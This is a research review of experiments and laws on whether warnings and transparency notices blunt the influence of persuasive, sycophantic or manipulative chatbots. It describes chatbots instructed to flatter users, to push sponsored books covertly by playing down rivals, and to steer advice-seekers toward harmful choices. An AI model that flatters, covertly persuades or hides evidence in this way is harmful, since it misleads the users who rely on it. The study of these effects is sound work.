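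In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) provide more indirect evidence. They instructed GPT-5.4 mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, or left it as it was. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to change its answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. Yet the 200 people who discussed policy with these chatbots trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one, and rated the sycophantic versions no differently from the ordinary one for trust, respect or satisfaction. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed moderate differences. It also did not ask people whether they had noticed the chatbot's bias.

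Unnoticed bias can't fully explain Ibrahim and colleagues' results, because their banners made people see the chatbot as less objective. People may have accepted that the chatbot had been flattering but thought it happened to be right about them. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a related tendency, the third-person effect, in which people believe a bias affects others more than themselves. None of these experiments tested it by asking warned users how much they thought the chatbot had influenced them compared with other people.

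Another possible cause is that people judge arguments separately from their source, which fits the identity-label experiments well. Gallegos and colleagues' messages contained statistics and quotations that seem equally relevant whoever collected them, and Boissin and colleagues conclude that their chatbot persuaded people through its facts and evidence. Judging arguments this way is partly reasonable, since a true statistic is still true when a chatbot quotes it. But users who know the source is an AI can still mistakenly treat the statistic as a fair sample of the evidence.

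A stronger version of the explanation holds that people remember an argument after they have forgotten its source, so the benefit of a warning fades. These experiments barely test this, because they measured opinions straight after the message or conversation. Researchers would have to ask the same people again weeks later. The explanation also fits Ibrahim and colleagues' study less well, because their chatbot mainly approved of people's own conduct, and approval may work through feelings that the banners left unchanged.

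People who choose, edit and extend a biased suggestion may come to regard it as their own view, which could make the argument even harder to separate from its source. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' result and the shift in Jakesch and colleagues' survey both fit this explanation. But that doesn't isolate the cause, because people who only read the same suggestions might have changed their minds just as much. A direct test would give some people the suggestions to write with and others the finished text to read, then warn half of each group.

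The last proposed cause is that a warning may contain nothing new. This is convincing for the identity label on the British chatbot, since almost everyone already knew it was an AI. It doesn't explain the results of Gallegos and colleagues. Only 31% of people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so the AI label was new information for many readers, but it still made almost no difference. Learning that the source is an AI seems to matter little unless people also take it as a sign of bias, as they seem to have done in Ballot and colleagues' study.

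A lack of new information cannot fully explain the weak effect of the sycophancy banners either. The banners lowered people's trust, so they must have informed some people or at least reminded them of what they already knew. Orchinik and Rand's warning may have given people more useful information, because it raised the possibility that someone had told the chatbot to persuade them.

If learning about AI protects people from its influence, those who know more about it should be harder to sway. Fisher and colleagues found this with politically biased chatbots, but they did not randomly assign participants' knowledge of AI, so some other difference between participants may explain the result. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies affected a broad range of users, not just those who knew little about technology, and that the effects persisted after controlling for familiarity with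 AI. Even users who know a great deal about language models may not know which facts a model left out of its reply.

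## Experiments with disclosures that state the source's purpose or leaning

A notice that a chatbot is an AI, or that it may agree too readily, does not tell users what belief the chatbot is promoting. Ibrahim and colleagues' banners warning of sycophancy, for example, lowered trust without clearly changing how people saw their quarrels. Telling users the source's aim or leaning has reduced its influence much more reliably than such notices in conversations about politics, but not in experiments on shopping and investing. Even where this disclosure works, it can make people less influenced by good advice as well as bad.

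### Showing users the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's British experiment, which found that an AI label made practically no difference, also had a third group. Before the chat, these 497 people saw a longer version of the "AI-generated" card. It began, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the policy the chatbot would argue for, and disclosed that the chatbot had been told to hide this goal. Below that were the chatbot's instructions, word for word, and a note that it would use facts, data and expert opinions. People had to keep the card open for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the warning during the chat.

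Attitudes moved towards the chatbot's side by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 when people also saw the instructions. After adjusting for people's starting views, seeing the instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with either other group.

The researchers' equivalence test ruled out any effect of the AI label larger than 3.7 points (p = 0.002). The likely range for the instructions' effect, a reduction of 4.4 to 9.2 points compared with no label, is entirely above that limit.

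The table shows what the instructions changed compared with the AI label alone.

| Outcome | Change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's side (0–100) | −6.8 | −9.3 to −4.4 |
| Awareness of an attempt to persuade (1–7) | +0.71 | +0.53 to +0.89 |
| Belief that the chatbot tried to manipulate them (1–7) | +0.62 | +0.41 to +0.83 |
| Arguing against the chatbot's points (1–7) | +0.49 | +0.31 to +0.67 |
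| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | −5.0 | −7.8 to −2.3 |
| Anger (1–7) | +0.13 | −0.02 to +0.27 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods (1–7) | −0.34 | −0.51 to −0.17 |
| Support for penalising the campaign (1–7) | +0.35 | +0.20 to +0.51 |

People who saw the instructions stayed engaged. They wrote slightly more messages than people with no label, and 15.5% used phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.5% of those who saw only the AI label. The chatbot's influence decreased on all 60 issues, although the statistical model pulls each issue's estimate towards the average, which makes a uniform result more likely.

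An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 claims as accurate, so the notice reduced the influence of claims that were mostly true but all on one side. This makes the experiment one of the closest tests so far of a warning about strategic selection. The fact-check covered only what the chatbot wrote, so it didn't measure how much the chatbot left out.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested one model with one style of persuasion, on issues they chose because people's views on them were easy to move. Participants also had to complete two rounds of chat. Outside an experiment, some people might close the window as soon as they saw a disclosure card, and this study couldn't measure that protection.

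### Why the purpose matters more than the label

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the result with the persuasion knowledge model, which Friestad and Wright proposed in 1994. According to this model, people know something about how persuaders work, and once they recognise an attempt to persuade them, they examine the message more critically and may resist it. A notice should therefore help only if it makes people recognise an attempt they would otherwise have missed.

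Nearly everyone already knew what the AI label disclosed, and the label didn't make people more aware of being persuaded. The instructions did, raising average awareness from about 4.6 with no label to 5.2 on the seven-point scale. People were already somewhat aware without a label, so the instructions probably confirmed what many of them suspected.

The notice disclosed the goal, the method and the order to hide the goal all at once, so the experiment can't show which of the three mattered. People may have reacted mainly to the secrecy. If so, a company that tells its chatbot to sell, but not to hide that goal, could lose less influence by disclosing the instruction. The lack of any clear rise in anger suggests that people weren't simply offended, but it doesn't show which part of the notice they reacted to.

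The study also doesn't prove that arguing back caused the smaller shift. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants about arguing back after measuring their attitudes, so people whose views hadn't moved might have inferred that they had argued. The disagreement in the transcripts is harder to explain this way, but only one participant in ten expressed any in those terms.

The model predicts that people who recognise a persuasion attempt will resist it, but not that they will resist it by the right amount. A shopper who recognises a sales pitch still doesn't know how many reviews the assistant read before it picked three of them.

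### Labels on sponsored recommendations

The best experiment so far on paid recommendations found that disclosure gave much less protection. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular eBook readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it afterwards. The software marked as sponsored a random fifth of the books each person saw. Some people used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading chatbots of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

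In one version, participants read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and each promoted book carried a "Sponsored" label. Afterwards, all participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favoured. The last column below gives the share of each participant's named books that were sponsored, averaged across participants, with those who noticed no bias counted as zero.

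| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| First in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

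People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the persuasive chatbot added about 41 percentage points. The warning and labels reduced this effect by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The likely range is from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so they may have removed more than a third of the chatbot's influence or none of it. Salvi and colleagues tested the unlabelled chatbot in January and the labelled one in February, with separately recruited groups, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

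These labels failed even though the warning had stated the chatbot's purpose. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books had sponsors but didn't connect this with how the chatbot described them. Much of the slant was in how the chatbot described the other books. It often gave them caveats or a short, flat description, and these two habits predicted whether someone would choose the sponsored book better than any form of praise did. This is a correlation, but it points to a weakness of product labels, since a "Sponsored" tag marks the book the chatbot praised but doesn't show that the chatbot played down the other four.

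The models were also told that the books would carry labels. They mostly used the same tactics as before, but occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot, by contrast, couldn't adapt to the notice.

People can also miss a label. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, describe an experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with a chatbot that carried no advertising, hidden advertising or labelled advertising. Half of those who got labelled advertising said they hadn't noticed any advertising language. In the British study, 79% of the people who saw the chatbot's instructions remembered them. Those instructions were hard to overlook because they appeared on a card that blocked the screen for ten seconds, and few shops would show their customers such a card.

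Another reason for the difference may be that people can think of more counterarguments in politics. Someone who already opposes a policy can usually say why. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look the books up online, so a shopper who had to choose one of five unfamiliar books had only the chatbot's descriptions to go on. The shopper may believe the warning and still have no better way to decide.

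### A warning that protected mistaken beliefs

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested a warning about a chatbot's political leaning. Each of their 2,144 American participants held at least one belief that mainstream economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed not to fabricate evidence, argued against the belief for three rounds.

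Before the chat, one group of participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A second group read the same text plus details of political donations or remarks by Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. A third group read only that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to correct this, and a fourth read nothing.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The shorter partisan warning reduced this fall to 0.93, cutting persuasion by 23%, and the longer one reduced it to 0.86, cutting persuasion by 28% (likely range 16% to 40%). The warning that named no direction made no significant difference, and probably cut persuasion by a sixth at most. Orchinik and Rand's general warning, which also mentioned deliberate manipulation, was more effective.

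But the chatbot was correcting mistakes, so a smaller shift was a worse result. With no warning, 34.4% of people gave up the mistaken belief entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the longer warning. Beliefs counted as mistaken if they contradicted the consensus of academic economists as ChatGPT understood it. Some economists would want to qualify a few of the six points, but even so, the warning seems unlikely to have improved anyone's understanding of economics.

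The warning was itself a case of strategic selection. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true statements and authentic photographs, but chose them according to the reader's party. Republicans learned that Altman had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, while Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inauguration. The two groups therefore formed opposite ideas of the same chatbot. Any company or politician could use the same method to make people distrust a rival's assistant.

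Participants also seem to have applied the warning without considering the direction of the bias. If a Republican who favours rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, and it then argues against rent control, she has reason to take the argument more seriously, because a left-wing bias would lead it to support rent control. Yet the warnings still reduced persuasion when DiGiuseppe and Robison took into account whether the mistaken belief fitted the person's party.

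The transcripts show no sign that people stopped paying attention or dismissed the chatbot. Those who saw the longer warning wrote more and argued more, much as the British participants did. Participants in one experiment were arguing against a hired advocate, while those in the other were arguing against a fair summary of the evidence. The second group held on to their mistakes even though they argued harder.

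### Being moved less and judging better

As the headlamp example showed, a warning can reduce a message's influence on the user (resistance) without bringing her beliefs closer to the truth or improving her choices (accuracy).

Suppose an assistant gives a user 100 pieces of advice. Each sound piece moves her belief 10 points towards the truth, and each misleading piece moves it 10 points away. If 80 pieces are sound, she gains 800 points and loses 200, a net gain of 600. A warning that halves the effect of every piece cuts her gain to 300. If only 20 pieces are sound, she loses 600 points overall. The same warning cuts her loss to 300, but ignoring the assistant would cut it to zero.

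A warning that makes a user discount all advice equally always leaves her between the results of trusting the assistant and ignoring it. She can do better than both only if she discounts misleading advice more than sound advice, and the more reliable the assistant is, the more selective she has to be. When 80 pieces of advice in 100 are sound, the warning has to reduce her trust in each misleading piece by four times as much as in each sound one just to avoid leaving her worse off than she would be without it.

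To test for this, researchers need a chatbot that gives sound advice to some people and bad advice to others, both with and without the disclosure, on a question with a right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, come closest to this design. Their participants set up a savings plan and chose between two funds that followed the same index but charged different fees. For example, if one fund takes $1 from each payment and 5% of the final value, and the other takes $2 and 3%, the second leaves the saver with about 1% more on payments of $100, whatever the index does, but the first is better for payments of $20. A simple calculation shows which fund is better, but few people do it.

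The chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, promoted either the better or the worse fund, chosen at random. Compared with no advice, the share of people choosing the better fund rose by 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot promoted it and fell by 29.3 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Another group used a chatbot from the saver's bank, which had a disclosed financial interest in the choice. People followed its advice about as readily as the neutral chatbot's, with no significant difference for either fund.

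The disclosure made savers neither more resistant to the advice nor more accurate. It may have had some effect that the experiment couldn't detect, because Greubel and colleagues introduced the bank and its interest together. If some people trust a bank's assistant more than an anonymous one, that trust could have offset their suspicion of its motives. Savers who knew about the interest also didn't know whether the bank earned its money on the better fund or the worse one. They would have had to work out the fees to learn that, and then they wouldn't have needed the advice.

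The largest reduction in influence came from a tool that annotates the chatbot's replies as they appear. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. About half of them used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply showed the type of pressure, and users could click to see the exact phrase, the tactic and the aim behind it.

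Beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 in the harmful direction without the tool and 3.3 with it, a reduction of 78%. Participants had picked their topics from those on which they were least sure of their views, so people can evidently resist without strong opinions if they are shown where the pressure is. In principle, tags on particular sentences could also help users keep the good advice and reject the bad, which a single notice at the start can't do. But every chatbot in the experiment had a harmful aim, so Smith and colleagues couldn't test whether people would also reject sound advice.

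Two features of the experiment probably made the tool look more effective than it is. The chatbot had instructions to back off when a user resisted, so people who objected faced less pressure. The tags also came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it recorded the tactic it was about to use. An outside tool would have to detect tactics from the text, which is difficult. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies independently, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs.

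| Experiment | What the chatbot promoted | Effect of the disclosure on its influence | Did people judge better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | One side of a policy question | Cut by about half | Unknown, since there was no right answer |
| Salvi and colleagues | Books sponsored at random | No significant change | Unknown, since there was no right answer |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Mainstream economic views | Cut by 23% to 28% | No, they kept more mistaken beliefs |
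| Smith and colleagues | Harmful beliefs | Cut by 78% | Yes, but nobody received sound advice |
| Greubel and colleagues | The better or the worse fund | No significant change | No clear change |

Disclosure reduced the truthful chatbot's influence by about a quarter, the one-sided advocate's by half and the manipulator's by more than three quarters. This comparison doesn't show that users can tell good advice from bad. The pattern would fit people discounting worse advice more heavily, but the disclosures also became more detailed in the same order, and the topics and measures differed. Researchers could test whether users can make this distinction by putting Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card above two chatbots, one defending a well-supported claim and the other attacking it.

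Halving the effect in the British study may have been too large or too small a correction. The chatbot's facts were mostly true and often new to people, so a careful reader might well have changed her mind somewhat. As in Orchinik and Rand's studies, no group saw balanced evidence, so the results can't show where well-informed opinion would settle.

### Whether the effect would last with daily use

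All five experiments measured the effect of a disclosure in a single session, but people who use an assistant every day may stop reading the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that a disclosure's effect may weaken as people get used to it. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of their tool. Some found repeated warnings a burden, and most ignored a panel that listed every tactic, so the final version interrupts the user only once.

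The British data allow a rough estimate of how much inattention could weaken a disclosure's effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the instructions reduced the shift by about 8.6 points among people who absorbed them. If only one in five daily users still absorbed them, the average reduction would be about 1.7 points out of a 13-point shift. This assumes that people who overlook the instructions get no benefit from them.

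That assumption may be too pessimistic, because people learn persuasion knowledge. A user who understands that a shop's assistant works on commission doesn't need a daily reminder. She could remain sceptical long after she stops noticing the banner, especially if she sometimes catches the assistant promoting a bad product. She could just as easily become less sceptical if its advice usually seems to work out, since she rarely finds out what it omitted.

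A disclosure notice helps users distinguish between sources if only assistants with something to sell display it. When every assistant displays it, users learn nothing from it about any particular one, and they may ignore it everywhere or distrust good and bad assistants alike.

A disclosure is also only as reliable as the company that writes it. Participants in the British study saw the chatbot's real instructions because the researchers had no reason to hide them. A campaign would have a reason to hide them, since people who read the instructions thought worse of the campaign's methods and were more willing to see it punished. It could describe its purpose as "helping you explore the issue" and keep most of its influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that purpose disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

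## What transparency laws make AI providers tell users

The researchers in the British experiment showed users the chatbot's instructions, but providers seldom have to do this. The main AI transparency laws in the European Union, California and New York require providers to disclose that a chatbot is an AI, but not its goal or what it leaves out. EU rules on political advertising and consumer sales come closer to addressing strategic selection, although lawmakers didn't design them for chatbots.

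### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires companies that put interactive AI systems on the market to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Other paragraphs require machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, notices to people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and labels on deepfakes. Organisations must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

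The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction with the system. A single prominent message, such as "You are interacting with an AI system", is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions is not, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant". The Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, including financial, legal and health advice, but these need only repeat that the system is an AI.

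Providers can skip the notice if it is obvious that the system is an AI. The Commission accepts this for coding assistants that only professional developers can use, but not for most chatbots open to the public, whose users may include children and people who know little about AI. It also regards the duty as not covering systems that don't interact directly with people, such as recommender systems, search tools that don't generate or modify content, and text autocompletion. A biased autocomplete tool could therefore shift its users' opinions, as in the co-writing experiments, without its provider having to give them this notice.

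The guidelines go further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. The Commission expects an agent to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. If a lamp maker's agent contacted the shopper, she would learn that it was acting for the maker. But if she had asked an agent to find her a headlamp, it could truthfully say that it was acting for her while earning a sales commission from the maker. The notice would then make the agent seem more impartial than it was.

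A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities. A recent amendment gave providers of existing generative systems until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, but it didn't delay the requirement to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

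### Political advertisements and paid recommendations

EU Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. If an advertiser uses personal data to target people, those people must also be told the main criteria and logic behind the targeting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, but they suggest it as a better model for rules on persuasive AI than labels that only identify the source as AI.

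The sponsor's name would help a user because it usually reveals which way the message leans. The targeting notice explains how the advertiser selected the audience, not how it selected the facts. A voter might learn from the notice that she saw an advertisement about a new bypass because she is over 50 and lives nearby, but not that the sponsor had commissioned three traffic studies and quoted only one.

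Article 50 doesn't require a chatbot to disclose that someone has paid for its product recommendation. Other laws may, and the European Commission stresses that existing consumer and platform rules still apply. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics, and the Consumer Rights Directive requires traders to describe those characteristics clearly before a sale. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use to rank items.

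The ban on misleading omissions comes closest to covering strategic selection of evidence, because a trader can break it without stating anything false. If a shop's own AI assistant praised a headlamp but left out that most owners had reported failures, a court might decide that the shop had concealed a main characteristic of the product. But these rules are for traders, and they offer no obvious help to someone whose chatbot takes her side in a family quarrel or gives her only one side of a political argument.

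Of these rules, only the platform rule requires a company to disclose anything about how it selects what people see. However, the Commission considers that it covers systems that, in principle, don't interact directly with users. Even if it applied to the headlamp assistant, the shopper still wouldn't learn from an explanation such as "we rank reviews by relevance and rating" that twelve owners had complained.

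### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, became law in October 2025. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The operator must display a clear notice that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI. It must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

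SB 243 also requires operators to tell all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right has drawn attention because the damages could be large. Chatbots used only for customer service are exempt, so a shop with a headlamp assistant would probably not have to tell its customers anything under this law.

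New York's first companion law, passed with the state's 2025–26 budget, requires a similar reminder for users of any age. According to the public radio station WSHU (2025), companies must remind users every three hours that they are not interacting with a human, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties against companies that don't.

Both states have since gone beyond requiring notices. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on 28 October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the text of the law, lists 12 features that chatbots may not use with minors. They include suggesting that the chatbot is human or has emotions, presenting its output as personal opinion, and engaging in "flattery or sycophancy with the user". The law covers most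 chatbots that hold a continuing conversation, despite the word "companion" in its title. It exempts chatbots that can discuss only customer service, research or technical help.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The bill protects adults much less, because a company may still offer them the banned features once it has checked their age. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the bill as one of several proposals for warning labels, but its text does not require a label.

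The law doesn't define sycophancy. Ye and colleagues' taxonomy includes selecting evidence that favours the user's view, so the attorney general could try to apply the ban to an assistant that leaves out evidence against that view. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the broad wording makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

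California's newer chatbot law, from September 2026, limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents to threats of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

### What the notices contain

The table sorts these duties by what a user learns from them.

| Rule | Who must act | What the user learns | Type of information | Clue to left-out evidence |
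|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, interactive systems | Provider | The system is an AI | Identity | None |
| AI Act, published text and deepfakes | Organisation using the AI | AI made or altered the content | Identity | None |
| Commission guidance on agents | Provider | The agent is an AI, and whom it acts for | Identity, and sometimes sponsor | Sometimes the direction of the slant |
| EU political advertising rules | Those behind the advertisement | It is political, who sponsors it and why it reached her | Sponsor, some purpose, selection of the audience | Usually the direction of the slant |
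| Digital Services Act | Online platform | The main ranking criteria | Rule of selection | Some, but chatbots are probably not covered |
| California SB 243 | Operator | The chatbot isn't human and may not suit some minors | Identity and suitability | None |
| New York's first companion law | Operator | The chatbot isn't human | Identity | None |
| New York S9051B | Operator | Nothing | None, since it bans behaviour | None |

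No rule in the table requires a chatbot to warn that it may be mistaken, biased or too agreeable. The nearest is California's notice about suitability for minors, which doesn't mention the chatbot's reliability. The warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues and Orchinik and Rand tested therefore went further than any of these laws require. A card stating the chatbot's aim and instructions, like the one in the British experiment, would go further still.

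The European Commission says the chatbot notice is meant to help people make informed decisions about a system's output, avoid relying on it too much and "calibrate their trust". The notice cannot help the headlamp shopper calibrate her trust, because she learns from it only that the assistant is an AI, not how the assistant picked its three reviews.

### Arguments for the mandates

A notice can be worth having even if it changes nobody's mind, because it lets people decide whether to confide in a machine, argue with one or let one sell them something. Article 50 serves this kind of autonomy well by requiring a clear notice no later than the first exchange. But the same reasoning would justify requiring more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite work arguing that covert influence is objectionable because it hides its purpose, and a company can display an AI label above a chatbot instructed to hide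 its purpose.

Identity labels are also easy to add, since providers can choose almost any format and most need only a sentence or a banner. Purpose disclosures would have greater drawbacks, and not only for manipulators. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that governments and other institutions could use chatbots to inform people and build support for their policies. A health ministry that disclosed its aim would probably persuade fewer people to get vaccinated, and the public might think worse of it.

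Labels can help people who don't know that they are dealing with a machine. Few participants in the British experiment needed that help, but they were chatting by text in a survey. People could be much less sure about a natural-sounding voice on the telephone. The Commission argues that people who are generally aware of chatbots may not recognise one when they meet it. Ballot and colleagues found that people who knew they were talking to an AI changed their minds less than those who believed it was human.

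California and the EU take different approaches to notifying people who don't realize they are talking to an AI. For adults, California's SB 243 requires a notice only where a reasonable person would be misled, which avoids telling people what they already know. However, operators must judge when a notice is due, and unusually trusting adults may not get one. The EU requires a notice on nearly every public chatbot, which reaches those adults but also shows the notice to many people who learn nothing from it.

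Journalists and regulators can check compliance with a disclosure mandate by opening the chatbot and looking for the label. Showing that an answer left out important evidence is harder, because it requires knowing what evidence the chatbot had. The penalties for violating these mandates are also substantial. However, providers may find it easy to comply without changing the advice their chatbots give.

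Another weakness of California's private lawsuits is that the person suing must have suffered an injury as a result of the violation. Someone who knew a chatbot was an AI and took its bad advice would struggle to show that a missing label caused her loss, and the experiments with identity labels would help the company's defence. Someone who believed she was talking to a human would have a much stronger case.

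The last argument for disclosure is that a company may drop a practice it would be ashamed to describe. In the British experiment, people who read the chatbot's instructions were more willing to see the campaign punished, so a campaign that had to publish such instructions would have a reason to change them. A label that only identifies the chatbot as AI has no such effect, because hardly any company is ashamed of using AI. Of the rules in the table, those on political sponsors are the most likely to deter anyone, because a sponsor's name can be embarrassing, though it doesn't reveal what the sponsor left out.

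### Arguments against them

Identity labels arguably give users little new information, at least for text chatbots that everyone recognises as AI. Repeating the label may not help. The Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see too often, but it also expects more reminders where the risks are greatest.

Few conversations last long enough to trigger the three-hour reminders in California and New York, so most people don't tire of them. The reminders do reach the heaviest users, who include people like those in the records of delusional episodes. But many of those people believed that their chatbot was conscious or had helped them make a great discovery, and a person can believe either while knowing that the chatbot isn't human. California also requires a reminder for minors to take a break, which may do more good because it interrupts the conversation.

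Another objection is that warnings reassure people without protecting them. Ibrahim and colleagues fear "a false sense of protection". They suggest that a label may make users feel they understand how the system works, and they cite research in which this feeling made people rely more on AI advice. Their own experiment gives little sign of this, since none of the banners clearly raised people's trust in the chatbot.

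Passing a disclosure law could falsely reassure politicians that they have dealt with the problem. That hasn't happened in California or New York, which both passed laws that rely partly on notices and then, within about eighteen months, restricted what chatbots may do. But two states are a small sample, and their newer laws mainly protect children, so adults may wait longer for protections beyond a label.

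Disclosure might also shift responsibility to the user, because a company can point out that it warned them. The laws limit this. The Commission states that a company that complies with Article 50 may still be breaking other parts of the AI Act. SB 243 leaves an operator's other legal duties in place, and New York's S9051B voids contract terms that try to waive or shift liability.

The objection is stronger if it concerns work rather than liability, because a notice meant to help people calibrate their trust still leaves them to do the calibrating. The headlamp shopper must find out how the assistant chose its reviews, estimate how many it left out and adjust her confidence to match. The company could do this more easily, but the law doesn't require it to share what it knows.

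### Biases that the provider cannot state

A stricter law could require every provider to disclose its chatbot's purpose. That would help most when the bias comes from an instruction, because the provider can publish the instruction. But if the bias comes from training, even an honest provider may have nothing to report.

In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, ordinary GPT-5.1 helped people no more than a chatbot built to confirm their guesses, although nobody had told GPT-5.1 to agree with them. If the law had required a card stating its purpose and instructions, the card could have been complete and accurate without mentioning agreement, and reading it might have made a user trust the chatbot more.

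A provider can measure some of these biases even if it never intended them. Conlon and Schwardmann, for example, counted how many of their chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning. A notice with that figure would show the user the direction of the slant and something about its size, which is more than a statement of purpose could. But their figure was an average for 30 particular decisions, and it rose when they added an instruction to boost people's confidence. A developer's published figure could therefore be wrong as soon as another company added its own instructions.

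Knowledge of a chatbot's biases is often divided between companies. A shop that uses another firm's chatbot knows which manufacturers pay it a commission but may not know how the model's training slants its answers. The developer may have measured the slant but not know about the commission. Article 50 requires the provider of an interactive system to notify users. A shop that only uses the chatbot and doesn't market it under its own name is a "deployer" under the act, and Article 50 gives deployers duties only for emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes and published text. If lawmakers only added "purpose" to the existing notice, the provider would have to disclose a purpose it might not know.

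Other biases remain unknown until someone looks for them. The models that Alessa and colleagues tested favoured the opening of a text in their summaries, though nobody had asked them to, and a reader could hardly have noticed this from the summaries alone. Before that measurement, a provider could honestly have given only a general warning that its summaries might be biased in ways it hadn't discovered.

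Penalties for inaccurate disclosures could make the disclosures less informative. A law that punished only knowingly false statements would give a company a reason not to test its chatbot, since it can't knowingly hide a bias it hasn't found. If the law punished every inaccuracy, companies would list every bias they could imagine, and users would learn nothing about the particular chatbot they were using.

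Users can't easily draw conclusions from a provider's silence. In Dye's model, managers with bad news could stay silent because outsiders couldn't tell them from managers who had no news. A provider that has found a bias can likewise pass for one that never looked. A duty to test would make it harder for providers to claim they hadn't looked. ABC News reports that legislation signed in California in September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess the risks their models pose to children and submit to independent audits.

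## Remedies that act on the selection itself

A disclosure warning is meant to make the user read the same evidence differently, while other measures change the information she receives. A second source can supply missing facts, the assistant can disclose how it chose its evidence, the user can search for more evidence herself, and developers or regulators can change how the assistant selects evidence.

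### Competing sources

Courts rely on hearing both sides, and Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when this works. They assumed that the parties can prove what they say but may leave things out. A user who reasons well and knows what facts exist and what each party wants may not need a second source, because the first will disclose what it knows if it expects her to distrust silence. If she is naive or poorly informed, adding rivals isn't generally enough, but it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, sum up the condition by saying that the sources reveal everything if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants it known.

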